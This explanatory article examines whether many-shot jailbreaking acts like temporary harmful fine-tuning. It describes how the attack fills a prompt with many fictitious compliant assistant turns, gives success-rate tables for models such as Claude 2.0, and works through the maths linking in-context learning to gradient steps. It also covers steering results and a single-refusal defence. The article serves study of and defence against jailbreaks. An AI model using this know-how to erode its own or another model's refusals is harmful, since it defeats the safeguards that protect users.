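# Many-shot jailbreaking and harmful fine-tuning: do examples in a prompt act like weight updates that undo safety training?

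## The two attacks, and what it would mean for them to be the same

Many-shot jailbreaking and harmful fine-tuning are two ways of making a large language model answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each time computing a probability for every possible next token. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the model's input, the prompt, with dozens or hundreds of example exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds a new request. In harmful fine-tuning, the attacker trains the model further on such exchanges, which changes the model itself. Some researchers hold that a prompt full of examples temporarily acts like a round of training. Others explain the prompt's effect as inference from evidence, or doubt that real language models do anything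 like training when they process examples.

### Weights, activations and training

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training that the program combines with the input text to compute its output. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in several of the experiments, has about eight billion weights. The weights stay the same whatever the user types, but the model also computes activations, which depend on the input. These are vectors (lists, here of several thousand numbers) that each layer computes for each token to encode the token and its context. A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. The program keeps activations only as long as it needs them for the current conversation.

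Training changes the weights. Developers take a text they want the model to produce and measure how improbable the model makes it, usually by the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability. An answer with a probability of one in ten scores 2.3, and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9, so lower means more likely. The gradient of this error is a list with one entry per weight, recording how fast the error would change if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step then moves all the weights a little way in the direction that reduces the error most:

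new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes many such steps, each on one example or a small batch, and most language model training uses some variant of it.

Safety training uses the same tool. Developers first train the model on written examples of good conduct, including refusals. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, point out that the format of these conversations matters. Special markers label each passage as system (the operator's standing instructions), user or assistant text. User text in the training data may contain anything, including abuse and harmful requests, but assistant text is nearly always well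 behaved because training is meant to shape it. A conversation in which the assistant has already misbehaved a hundred times is therefore very different from the safety training data.

Language models can also pick up a task without further training. A model given a list of English words with their French translations, followed by one more English word, will supply the French. In this process, called in-context learning, the model adapts to examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. Each example, a question with its answer, is a demonstration or "shot".

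### The two attacks

Many-shot jailbreaking uses in-context learning to overcome safety training. The attacker writes a fictitious dialogue in which the assistant answers one harmful request after another, puts the real request at the end, and sends it all as a single prompt. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) extended earlier attacks from a handful of demonstrations to hundreds. Prompts that long had only just become practical, because the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens to as many as ten million. The basic attack requires access through a programming interface, because consumer chat applications do not let users insert invented assistant turns. The work originated at Anthropic, which told other developers about the weakness in advance and added mitigations to its own systems, according to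 its post announcing the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024).

Harmful fine-tuning requires a different kind of access, either to the weights themselves or to a service that trains a model on a customer's data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, write it in a form that invites comparison with the prompt. Take the N harmful question-and-answer pairs that would have filled the prompt, and use them as training data:

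Θ_harm = Θ₀ − η · Σᵢ ∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ), for i = 1 to N

Here Θ₀ is the weights of the safety-trained model, L is the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer yᵢ to the request xᵢ, and ∇L is its gradient. The resulting model, Θ_harm, is more likely to give such answers.

The two attacks clearly differ in how long their effects last. A many-shot prompt affects only the conversation it appears in, so an attacker has to send the demonstrations again in each new one. Other users are unaffected because the model's weights have not changed. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so anyone who uses that copy of the model gets the altered behaviour, without any demonstrations, until someone trains it away. Anil and colleagues define in-context learning as learning "with no updates to parameters" (that is, weights), and Chen and colleagues, who favour the comparison with fine-tuning, call the prompt's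 effect "ephemeral". Any claim that the two attacks are the same must therefore be about what happens while the model is processing the prompt.

### How refusal gives way as shots are added

The main experiments of Anil and colleagues used Claude 2.0, a model that Anthropic released in 2023. For requests of four harmful kinds they counted how often a classifier, a program that sorts answers into refusals and compliance, found that the model had complied. The percentages for a selection of prompt lengths are these:

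| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Regulated content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

In Anil and colleagues' summary, the attack fails completely at five shots and works consistently at 256. "Consistently" overstates the result, since the model still refused most of the violent or hateful requests at 205 shots, but the success rate rises steeply and shows no plateau. Other behaviours took fewer shots to elicit. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about eight shots. On yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy, all five models tested (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) gave the undesirable answer almost every time after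 about 128 shots.

These findings are about models from 2023. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested later open models and found that harmful demonstrations still raised compliance in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B but had little effect on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Chen and colleagues measured success rates of only about 10% on the commercial models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

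Success rates say little about short prompts, where nearly every entry is close to zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood of particular harmful answers, averaged over many requests and many draws of demonstrations. This number starts to fall well before the model visibly complies. It also stays large, often in the hundreds, because any one long answer, word for word, is improbable even for a model that is happy to comply in other words. As the number of shots n grows, it follows a power law:

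−E[log P(harmful answer | n shots)] = C·n^(−α) + K

E stands for the average. With one shot, the right-hand side is C + K, so C sets the starting difficulty of the attack. The exponent α sets how fast further shots reduce the difficulty. K is a floor that the average cannot fall below, however many shots the attacker adds. If K is zero, there is no floor.

When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log C − α·log n, a straight line on log-log axes, which is why the literature calls C the intercept and α the slope. Suppose α is 0.5. Halving the negative log-likelihood then takes four times as many shots. If a developer doubles C, the attacker also needs four times as many shots to reach the same negative log-likelihood, which is a serious obstacle when the context window is short but only a delay when it is long. If the developer reduces α to zero, adding more shots no longer improves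 the attack. Researchers disagree about whether safety training raises C or reduces α to zero.

When Anil and colleagues relabelled the speakers in the fictitious dialogue, C changed but α barely did. They also found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a larger exponent α, so they learned faster from the prompt and might be easier to attack this way. Ackerman and Panickssery later found the same power law in Llama-3.1-8B.

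The same kind of curve appears on harmless tasks. Anil and colleagues gave the base model underneath Claude 2.0 demonstrations from six question-answering datasets, including tests of logic, trivia and common sense, and the error again fell as a power law. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanism as in-context learning in general. If so, a defence that disables many-shot jailbreaking may also damage in-context learning.

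The shape of the curve is weak evidence that the prompt acts as hidden training. Anil and colleagues note that a language model's error in ordinary training also falls roughly as a power law in the amount of data, but a simplified model in their appendix produces a power law without any gradient steps. This model condenses each demonstration into one vector, a single attention component averages these vectors, and everything that follows depends on the prompt only through that average. With randomly drawn demonstrations, the average settles as their number n grows, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of −1. Anil and colleagues left others to test whether real models work this way.

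### Three claims that often run together

The statement that many-shot jailbreaking "is" temporary fine-tuning can mean at least three things.

(a) Both attacks produce the same behaviour. This is true in the loosest sense, since both can make a model answer requests it used to refuse. In a stricter sense, both attacks would have to produce the same answers after the same number of examples, and affect requests unlike those examples to the same extent.

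(b) The model's computation on the prompt amounts to gradient steps on the examples. The claim is that processing N demonstrations and then a request gives the same output as training the model on those N demonstrations and then giving it only the request.

(c) Both attacks change the model's activations in the same way. The request would then have a similar vector at each layer under both attacks, and both would weaken the same internal features that normally trigger a refusal.

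Evidence for one of these claims is often only weak evidence for the others. Two models can comply equally often for different reasons. One model's activations may no longer mark the request as harmful, while the other's may still do so but have less influence on the response than the pattern of a hundred compliant answers. Claim (a) would then be true and claim (c) false. Claim (c) could also be true without claim (b), if the demonstrations pushed the activations in the same direction as fine-tuning does but through a process that involves nothing like a gradient. But if (b) held exactly, the stricter version of (a) would follow, at least for fine-tuning that takes the same steps.

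Claim (b) is also easy to confuse with the weaker claim that some weight change would reproduce the prompt's effect. *Learning without training* (2025) shows how to compute such a change and confirms it numerically in a small transformer (the standard design of language models) trained on linear regression. But a weight change that reproduces the right output for a given prompt may be nothing like the one that training on the demonstrations would produce. Chen and colleagues assert the stronger equivalence. They describe a model under a many-shot attack as "structurally isomorphic" to the fine-tuned one, which covers both (b) and (c).

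If (b) is right, researchers should be able to predict what long prompts do from what they know about harmful fine-tuning, and a remedy for one attack might also work against the other. If only the loose form of (a) is right, a developer who has dealt with one attack has learned very little about the other.

### Three views

Chen and colleagues defend the fine-tuning view, that each harmful demonstration in a prompt has the effect of a small gradient step towards compliance. On this view, a many-shot jailbreak is harmful fine-tuning that lasts only as long as the prompt does.

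On the Bayesian view, a trained model has several possible ways of behaving, each with a prior probability. The demonstrations are evidence that raises the posterior probability (the probability after seeing the examples) of the behavior that complies with harmful requests. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) takes this view, stating that demonstrations "accumulate log-likelihood evidence in favor of the harmful mode".

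Sceptics hold that in-context learning in real language models is not gradient descent, though it may be in small or simplified models, and that other mechanisms explain it. One possible mechanism is the induction head, an attention component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copies what came after it. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) lists induction heads among the existing accounts of in-context learning.

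The fine-tuning view depends on claim (b), which the sceptics deny. The Bayesian view is compatible with (b) being true or false, because it describes what the model concludes from the examples, not how the layers reach that conclusion. A Bayesian could accept that the layers carry out something like gradient steps, and a sceptic could accept that their output looks Bayesian, so evidence against one view is not automatically evidence for another.

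## How a prompt can be rewritten as a change of weights

Two mathematical results support the idea that a prompt can substitute for training. The first shows that, on simple regression problems, an attention layer with specially chosen weights computes exactly what a small model would predict after a gradient step on the examples in the prompt. The second shows that, for any prompt and nearly any transformer block, a formula gives a weight change that has the same effect on a single token as the whole prompt. The two results rest on different assumptions, and only the first involves a gradient in the ordinary sense.

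### Attention as a weighted sum

An attention layer multiplies each token's activation by three weight matrices to get three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of the current token's query with the earlier token's key. It then adds up the earlier tokens' values, each multiplied by its score. Before this sum, standard models apply a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. Softmax complicates the algebra, so much of the theory leaves it out and studies "linear attention", which uses the raw scores.

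The literature also uses "query" for the question at the end of a prompt. Below, "query vector" means the vector inside attention, and "query token" means the token at which the model produces its answer.

### A gradient step inside an attention layer

Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers (x, y), and the task is to find a weight w so that w·x predicts y. The usual error for one pair is ½(w·x − y)², and its gradient is (w·x − y)·x. Start at w = 0, with the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a learning rate of 0.1:

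- gradient from (1, 2): (0 − 2) × 1 = −2
- gradient from (2, 4): (0 − 4) × 2 = −8
- new weight: 0 − 0.1 × (−2 − 8) = 1

For a new input of 3, the updated model predicts 3. Both examples fit w = 2, so the right answer is 6. One step has moved the prediction halfway from 0 to 6.

Now give the same examples to a linear attention layer. Let each example's key be its x, let its value be its y, and let the query vector be the new input, 3. The scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. The weighted sum of the values is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 3, the same prediction. The two calculations agree because they multiply the same numbers in a different order:

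(η · Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ) · x = η · Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

Training computes the left bracket first and stores the result as a weight, while attention computes the right bracket without storing anything.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) proves this for linear regression with any number of inputs and outputs, and gives the weight matrices that do it. If the starting weight w₀ is not zero, each example's value must be its current error, w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ, so the layer's value matrix must include w₀. The paper's formula averages the error over the examples, while the calculation above sums it, so the formula needs a learning rate of 0.2 to produce the same step.

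Each further layer can take another gradient step. The attention layer updates the example tokens as well as the query token, replacing each y with the difference between y and the current prediction for that example. After one layer, the pair (1, 2) has become (1, 1), and (2, 4) has become (2, 2). A second layer then adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 to the query's prediction, raising it from 3 to 4.5. A second gradient step on the weight would move w from 1 to 1.5 and give the same prediction.

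Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) independently reached a similar result in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, but their design is more complex and uses several layers, including MLPs, to carry out a single step. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether training would find those weights.

They also tested whether training produces their construction. They trained a single linear attention layer on randomly generated regression tasks, mostly with ten examples of ten inputs each, and compared it with one gradient step at the best learning rate. The predictions were almost identical, and after a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the construction. When the inputs went beyond the range used in training, the layer's errors grew at the same pace as those of gradient descent.

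The match with gradient descent was looser in more realistic models. Transformers with two or five layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and von Oswald and colleagues could reproduce their behaviour only with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. Adding softmax and normalisation, as in standard transformers, weakened the match. When x and y were separate tokens, as a question and its answer are in text, a two-layer model needed its first layer to copy them into one token and matched only one gradient step.

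The networks in these experiments were trained only on regression, where a step of gradient descent is close to the best thing a single linear layer can do. The experiments show that the architecture can implement gradient descent and that training can produce this behavior. Language models are trained on text, and learning to predict the next word does not obviously lead to the same solution. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their findings as restricted to "small Transformers and simple regression problems".

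### Softmax and classification

Language models choose a next word, which is closer to classification than to predicting a number. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) studied a classification task and kept softmax in the model. The prompt contains points on a sphere, each labelled with one of several classes, and the model must predict the class of a new point.

For some tasks, one softmax attention layer can provably carry out a step of kernel gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and in kernel gradient descent each example affects the prediction for a new input according to that similarity. Softmax takes the exponential of each attention score. For vectors of length one, this exponential is proportional to the radial basis function kernel, in which similarity falls off quickly with distance. Examples close to the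 question therefore count for much more than distant ones.

Softmax also divides by the sum of all the exponentials, so the effective learning rate depends on the question and is smaller when many examples lie near it. In this one-layer model, changing the learning rate scales all the class scores equally, so this changes the model's confidence but not which class scores highest. But fine-tuning uses a single learning rate, applied before anyone asks a question, so no single fine-tuned model would match the prompted model's probabilities on every question.

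Trained layers behaved much like the predicted algorithm. The proof assumes that the layer has one attention head (one set of query, key and value matrices) and that the implicit model's weights start at zero, so it has no prior knowledge of the classes. The second assumption is reasonable for a puzzle with arbitrary labels, but it would be odd for a safety-trained model, which already strongly favors some responses to harmful requests over others.

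### Carrying the idea over to GPT models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the same argument about language models trained on ordinary text. They again leave out softmax. Each demonstration token i, with key kᵢ and value vᵢ, then contributes vᵢ(kᵢ · q) to the output for the query vector q. This equals (vᵢkᵢᵀ)q, where vᵢkᵢᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row r and column c is the r-th entry of vᵢ times the c-th entry of kᵢ. All the demonstrations together therefore act like one matrix added to another:

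output = (W_ZSL + ΔW_ICL) q, with ΔW_ICL = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

In linear attention, a weight matrix W_ZSL (ZSL stands for zero-shot learning) gives the output when there are no demonstrations. Demonstrations add to this matrix a sum of terms, each of which multiplies a value vector by a key vector. A gradient step changes a linear layer's weights by a sum of the same form, with each term multiplying an error signal by an input. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the values as "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

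The algebra is correct once softmax is removed, but the comparison with gradients is an analogy. In the regression construction, the values are errors because von Oswald and colleagues chose weights that make them errors. The derivation for GPT holds even if its values are not errors or the gradient of any loss. The layer also computes W_ZSL afresh from the question's tokens, so W_ZSL is not a set of stored weights that training could have updated.

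Dai and colleagues backed the analogy with experiments on two GPT models, of 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six classification datasets covering sentiment, news topics and logical inference. They put up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt. For comparison they fine-tuned the model on the same demonstrations, in the same order, one step per example, and changed only the matrices that produce keys and values. They then measured how alike the results were:

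| Measure, averaged over six datasets | GPT 1.3B | GPT 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Of the answers that fine-tuning corrected, share that the prompt also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| Cosine similarity between the two changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 |
| The same, with a random change in place of fine-tuning | 0.002 | −0.001 |
| Rank correlation between the two orderings of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 |

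Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The figures in the table are small but clearly above chance, so the prompt and the fine-tuning have something in common. With a cosine of 0.2, only 4% of the squared length of one change lies along the direction of the other.

The high percentages in the top row are weaker evidence than they seem, because the prompted model answered most questions correctly anyway. On the sentiment dataset SST2, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the examples in the prompt. A model that gets 92.7% of all questions right will get most of the few that fine-tuning corrected. The measure also ignores the many questions that only the prompted model answered correctly. A gap of almost 19 points is hard to reconcile with strict equivalence between the two procedures,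 at least for this form of fine-tuning.

Dai and colleagues also tested the gradient interpretation by borrowing momentum, a running average of past gradients that often improves optimisers. They added a running average of past values to attention, which raised average accuracy on six in-context learning tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But they also note that the change strengthens attention's preference for recent tokens, which was already known to help language models, so the gain can be explained without the gradient interpretation. They acknowledge that attention with softmax may work in a more complex way than their approximation, and other researchers have since re-examined the claim in pretrained models.

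### The token patch

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues at Google leave attention unchanged and look instead for the equivalent weight change in the MLP that follows it. This approach needs no assumption about softmax.

The MLP's first operation is to multiply the vector it receives from attention by a weight matrix W. For a given query token, call that vector a when the prompt has no examples, and a_C when it has them. With examples, the MLP computes W·a_C. The aim is to find a matrix M such that adding it to W gives the same result without the examples:

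(W + M)·a = W·a_C

Subtracting W·a from both sides leaves M·a = W·(a_C − a). This is one condition on one vector, and a matrix has far more entries than that, so many different matrices satisfy it. Dherin and colleagues pick the smallest, measured by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the token patch:

M = W·(a_C − a)·aᵀ / |a|²

Multiplying M by a gives W·(a_C − a), as required, because aᵀ·a equals |a|² and cancels the denominator. M is also the smallest matrix that meets this requirement. Any other solution equals M plus some matrix N with N·a = 0. Each row of M is a multiple of a, and each row of N is perpendicular to a, so by Pythagoras the squared norm of M + N is the squared norm of M plus that of N. Adding N therefore only makes the patch bigger. The formula fails only if a is zero.

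The patch has rank 1, so all its rows are multiples of a single vector, a. It therefore responds only to the part of the input that lies in the direction of a.

Suppose W is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. For some query token, attention gives (1, 0) without the examples and (1, 2) with them. The difference is (0, 2), so the formula gives a patch with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Adding the patch to W gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). Applied to (1, 0), this matrix gives (1, 2), the same output W gives when the examples are in the prompt.

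For a second query token, attention gives (0, 1), and the same patched matrix returns (0, 1), so the patch has no effect on it. If the examples in the prompt would have moved this token too, say to (3, 1), it needs its own patch. For a third token at (1, 1), the matrix returns (1, 3), regardless of what the examples would have done to it.

Real transformer blocks also have a skip connection, which adds the output of attention directly to the output of the MLP. A patch to W cannot correct the part that bypasses W, so Dherin and colleagues also add a_C − a to the bias, a constant vector that the block adds at the end. They then apply the procedure layer by layer. Once the patched first layer gives the right output, the second layer receives the right input and needs only its own patch, and so on. In their numerical check with ten layers, the patched model's activations without the prompt matched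 the original model's activations with the prompt to about one part in a million.

### Patches for current language models

Many current models have no bias terms and have more complicated MLPs. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, by Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, covers these models. In Gemma, Google's family of open models, two weight matrices receive the output of attention, so each gets a rank-1 patch of the kind above. To replace what is missing from the skip connection, they adjust a vector of scaling factors that multiplies the MLP's output entry by entry. Each factor changes by the missing amount divided by the corresponding entry of the output. The paper gives similar formulas for the designs of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and several other families.

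They tested the method on the one-billion-weight version of Gemma 3. One prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot. The original model received the prompt, while the patched model received neither the prompt nor the words it had already produced, because the patches accounted for both. With 32-bit numbers, the two models chose the same word every time. With the 16-bit numbers common in practice, they agreed on 87.5% of the words, because the scaling patch divides by entries that can be close to zero. A more stable version of the formula restored agreement to 100%. The method also worked on a larger Gemma model with an image in the prompt, and on Falcon, an open model with a different architecture.

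Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute all the patches for every word. Each time, they first ran the original model with the full prompt to find out what the patched model should produce. The patches therefore record the prompt's effect after the model has processed it, so they are not a faster way to get the same output.

Infinitely many other weight changes would give the same output. Goldwaser and colleagues chose their patches partly because rank-1 changes are small and easy to interpret, and they note that in theory a change to the final layer alone could reproduce the effect of the entire prompt. A model could therefore appear to "learn" from its demonstrations in every layer or only in the last, depending on which equivalent patch a researcher computes. Because the location and form of the patch are partly the researcher's choice, they reveal less about the model than the exact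 match in outputs might suggest.

### Any prompt, any weights

An exact token patch exists for every prompt, even one with no examples, and for every setting of the weights, even the random numbers a network has before training. An untrained network learns nothing useful from its prompt, so the existence of a patch cannot explain why a trained model does. Chen and colleagues apply the patch to many-shot jailbreaks, but they need more than its existence to explain why the jailbreaks work, because harmless prompts have token patches too.

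Dherin and colleagues connect their patches to gradient descent. They add one token to the prompt at a time and compute the patch for each length, which gives a sequence of weight matrices W₁, W₂, W₃ and so on. They then show that each change from one matrix to the next is a gradient step with a learning rate of 1/|a|², on a loss that differs from step to step. This does not prove claim (b), that the model's computation on the prompt amounts to gradient steps on the examples, although it can look that way on a quick reading.

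However, any sequence of weight changes can take this form, according to a remark in the paper. For example, suppose a single weight w moves from 0 to 5 and then to −3. With a learning rate of 1, the first move is a gradient step on the loss −5w, whose gradient is −5, and the second is a gradient step on the loss 8w, whose gradient is 8. Even a sequence of random values would count as "gradient descent" in this sense, because the losses are chosen afterwards to fit the changes.

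Claim (b) requires a particular loss, the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated answers, chosen before the prompt's effect is examined. In the general result, the loss is derived from that effect, specifically from how much each further token changes the output of attention. Dherin and colleagues say that the substance of their result is this structure, not the gradient form itself.

In one special case, linear attention with the right weights, the token patch matches a gradient step on an ordinary regression loss. For the earlier examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the MLP can be reduced to two weights, 0 for the input and −1 for the target. With suitable keys, the token patch for the query 3 changes these weights to 1 and −1. The new input weight, 1, is the same w that the gradient step produced. The two match exactly only because the attention weights were chosen to make them match.

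For standard softmax attention, the evidence is an experiment by Dherin and colleagues on a one-layer transformer already trained on regression with two inputs. They gave it a growing list of examples and computed the token patch for a new question at each length. They also fine-tuned the MLP's weights on the same examples with stochastic gradient descent, one example at a time, at a learning rate tuned for the task. Error on new questions fell similarly with prompting and fine-tuning, and the token patch pointed in a closely similar direction to the fine-tuning update.

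This is better evidence for claim (b) than the algebra, since nothing forced the two to agree. But the model had a single layer and had been trained only to do regression from examples in its prompt. Like the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, the result shows that the patch of a network trained for this task resembles a gradient step, but not whether the patch of a chat model resembles a gradient step on the dialogue in its prompt.

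Another experiment replaced attention with a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The token patch exists for this network too. With attention, each further example changed the patch less until it settled, but with the recurrent network the patch kept fluctuating. Recurrent networks are also known to be poor at in-context learning. Good in-context learners therefore differ from bad ones in how the patch changes as the prompt grows, which has to be measured in the model in question.

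### One patch for each token, one set of weights for all

Fine-tuned weights stay the same for every request and every word of an answer, but the token patch changes from word to word because it depends on a, the output of attention for one particular token. In the two-dimensional example, the patch for a token at (1, 0) had no effect on a token at (0, 1). Dherin and colleagues conclude that, for general transformer blocks, no fixed weight change can represent a prompt exactly.

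A single fixed change to the weights could still approximate the prompt's effect. To find one, Dherin and colleagues computed the exact patch for each of a set of sample questions, then used least squares to find the one matrix that best reproduced the effects of all the patches. They call this matrix a "thought patch". They built thought patches for a one-layer transformer trained on regression, using between 1 and 100 sample questions, and tested each on 100 new questions. Patches built from few samples worked on those samples but did badly on other questions. With 100 samples, the patched model without the prompt was nearly as accurate as the original model with it, including on questions not used to build the patch.

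How well the thought patch works depends on the task. In linear regression, all the examples reflect the same fixed coefficients, which a single weight change can encode. Harmful demonstrations might likewise teach one general rule, such as "comply with everything", and one patch could then reproduce most of their effect. But their effect might vary by request, for example by being stronger for requests that resemble the demonstrations. A single patch built from one kind of request would then work poorly for others. The regression experiment can't show which is true.

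Goldwaser and colleagues likewise caution that weight changes can reproduce a prompt's effect, but this does not mean the transformer "explicitly executes this exact learning algorithm". They also warn that the equivalence breaks when the patch for one token is used to generate longer text, because attention to the newly generated words disturbs it.

### Turning gradient steps into changes of activations

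*COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) works in the opposite direction, turning a weight update into a change in activations. It computes a gradient on a few examples, works out how the corresponding gradient step would change the model's activations, and adds that change to them directly, without altering the weights. Adding a vector to the activations to change a model's behaviour is called activation steering. The usual way to find the vector is to subtract the average activation on undesired answers from the average on desired ones.

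If Z(x) is the activation for a new prompt x at some layer, and θ stands for the weights, then for a small learning rate the change in Z(x) after one step on N examples is approximately

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) · Σᵢ ∇Z(x) · ∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the error on example i, and ∇Z(x) measures how the activation for x changes with each weight. Each term in the sum measures how much learning from example i would change the activation for x. Calculating ∇Z(x) for every new prompt takes a lot of compute, so Sharma and Trivedi offer two shortcuts. COLD-Kernel assumes that every example affects every new prompt equally, which reduces the sum to one average vector that is the same for all prompts. COLD-FD (for "finite difference") moves all the weights a tiny distance along the summed gradient. It then runs the model once with the original weights and once with the moved ones, and scales up the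 difference between the activations.

They tested both on questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour they wanted, and counted how often the model preferred it. They also tried putting ten examples in the prompt. For Llama-2-7b-chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, the results with 50 examples for COLD-FD, each showing only the desired answer, were these:

| Target behaviour | No examples | Ten examples in the prompt | COLD-FD |
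|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Corrigibility | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Hallucination | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Preferring short-term reward | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Sycophancy | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The approximated gradient step worked better than the prompt on all seven behaviours. On four of them, the prompt changed the model's behaviour in the wrong direction, while the gradient step raised the score or left it roughly the same. If a prompt acted like a gradient step on its examples, the scores in the two columns on the right should at least change in the same direction. The comparison is not a fair test of that idea, because Sharma and Trivedi designed it to compare ways of steering, and the prompt held only ten examples, against 50 for the gradient step, because more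 would not fit in the context window. A larger set of demonstrations might have behaved differently. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the two are interchangeable in a real chat model.

The goal was to increase refusal, the opposite of a jailbreak, and refusal did increase in both cases, but only on multiple-choice questions. When the model wrote free text and another model scored its refusal out of ten, COLD-FD scored 4.92, essentially the same as the 4.88 without steering. COLD-FD's results also varied by task. It did much better than COLD-Kernel on most of the two-choice questions but largely failed to match the opinions of different demographic groups in a survey, where COLD-Kernel did best. Sharma and Trivedi do not know why.

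COLD-Steer shows that changing a model's activations can imitate a small change of weights closely enough to steer several open models with seven to nine billion weights. Claim (c), that both attacks change the activations in the same way, would require a many-shot prompt to produce a similar match. But COLD-Steer gets its gradients by running the model backwards over the examples, as ordinary training does. A model that reads demonstrations in a prompt only runs forwards, so the method's success is no evidence that reading them produces the same change.

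## The case that a many-shot jailbreak is temporary harmful fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues based the fine-tuning view on a measurement of how demonstrations move the activation of a harmful question, and they explained the movement with Sharma and Trivedi's formula for steering. From that explanation they derived a defence, which is to put a single refusal example at the end of the prompt. The defence works very well in their tests, but the explanation assumes the equivalence it is supposed to prove and cannot explain why the defence depends so much on where the example is placed.

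### The drift of a harmful question

To track the activation, Chen and colleagues ran a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts through the model one at a time. They then applied principal component analysis to the activations, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. When plotted along the top two directions, harmful prompts fell in one region and harmless prompts in another. The researchers then put harmful demonstrations in front of a fixed harmful question and plotted the last token's activation on the same axes.

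With one demonstration, the activations in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B lay in the harmful region, and the models refused. With 16, the activations formed a separate cluster on the harmless side, and the clusters for 2, 4 and 8 lay in order between them. Chen and colleagues call this drift "near-linear" and conclude that each demonstration adds a small push in the same direction.

The order of the clusters is good evidence that the effect of demonstrations accumulates, but it does not show that each demonstration adds the same amount. If each did, the gap between 8 and 16 demonstrations would be eight times the gap between 1 and 2, and Chen and colleagues report no distances. They also fitted the map to short, isolated prompts, and a question at the end of a long dialogue differs from those in more ways than the harmfulness of the dialogue. Measuring how much of the drift comes from harmful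 content would require asking the same question after 16 harmless exchanges, and they report no such test.

A place on the harmless side doesn't guarantee compliance either. At 32 demonstrations, twice as many as in the last cluster, Qwen still gave no harmful answer to about 60% of the requests in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. This comparison is rough, because the map follows a fixed question and the success rate is an average over many.

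### From drift to gradient steps

Chen and colleagues explain the drift in two ways. In terms of weights, they read the way the token patch changes with each further token of the prompt as stochastic gradient descent. In terms of activations, they write the activation of the question x under attack as

Z*(x; θ) = Z(x; θ − (η/N) · Σᵢ ∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ))

As before, θ is the weights and L is the negative log-likelihood. The sum runs over the N harmful demonstrations. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a small change in a function from its rate of change, turns the right-hand side into the formula Sharma and Trivedi use for the shift in activations. Chen and colleagues conclude that processing N examples moves the activations in exactly the same direction as a gradient step on those examples.

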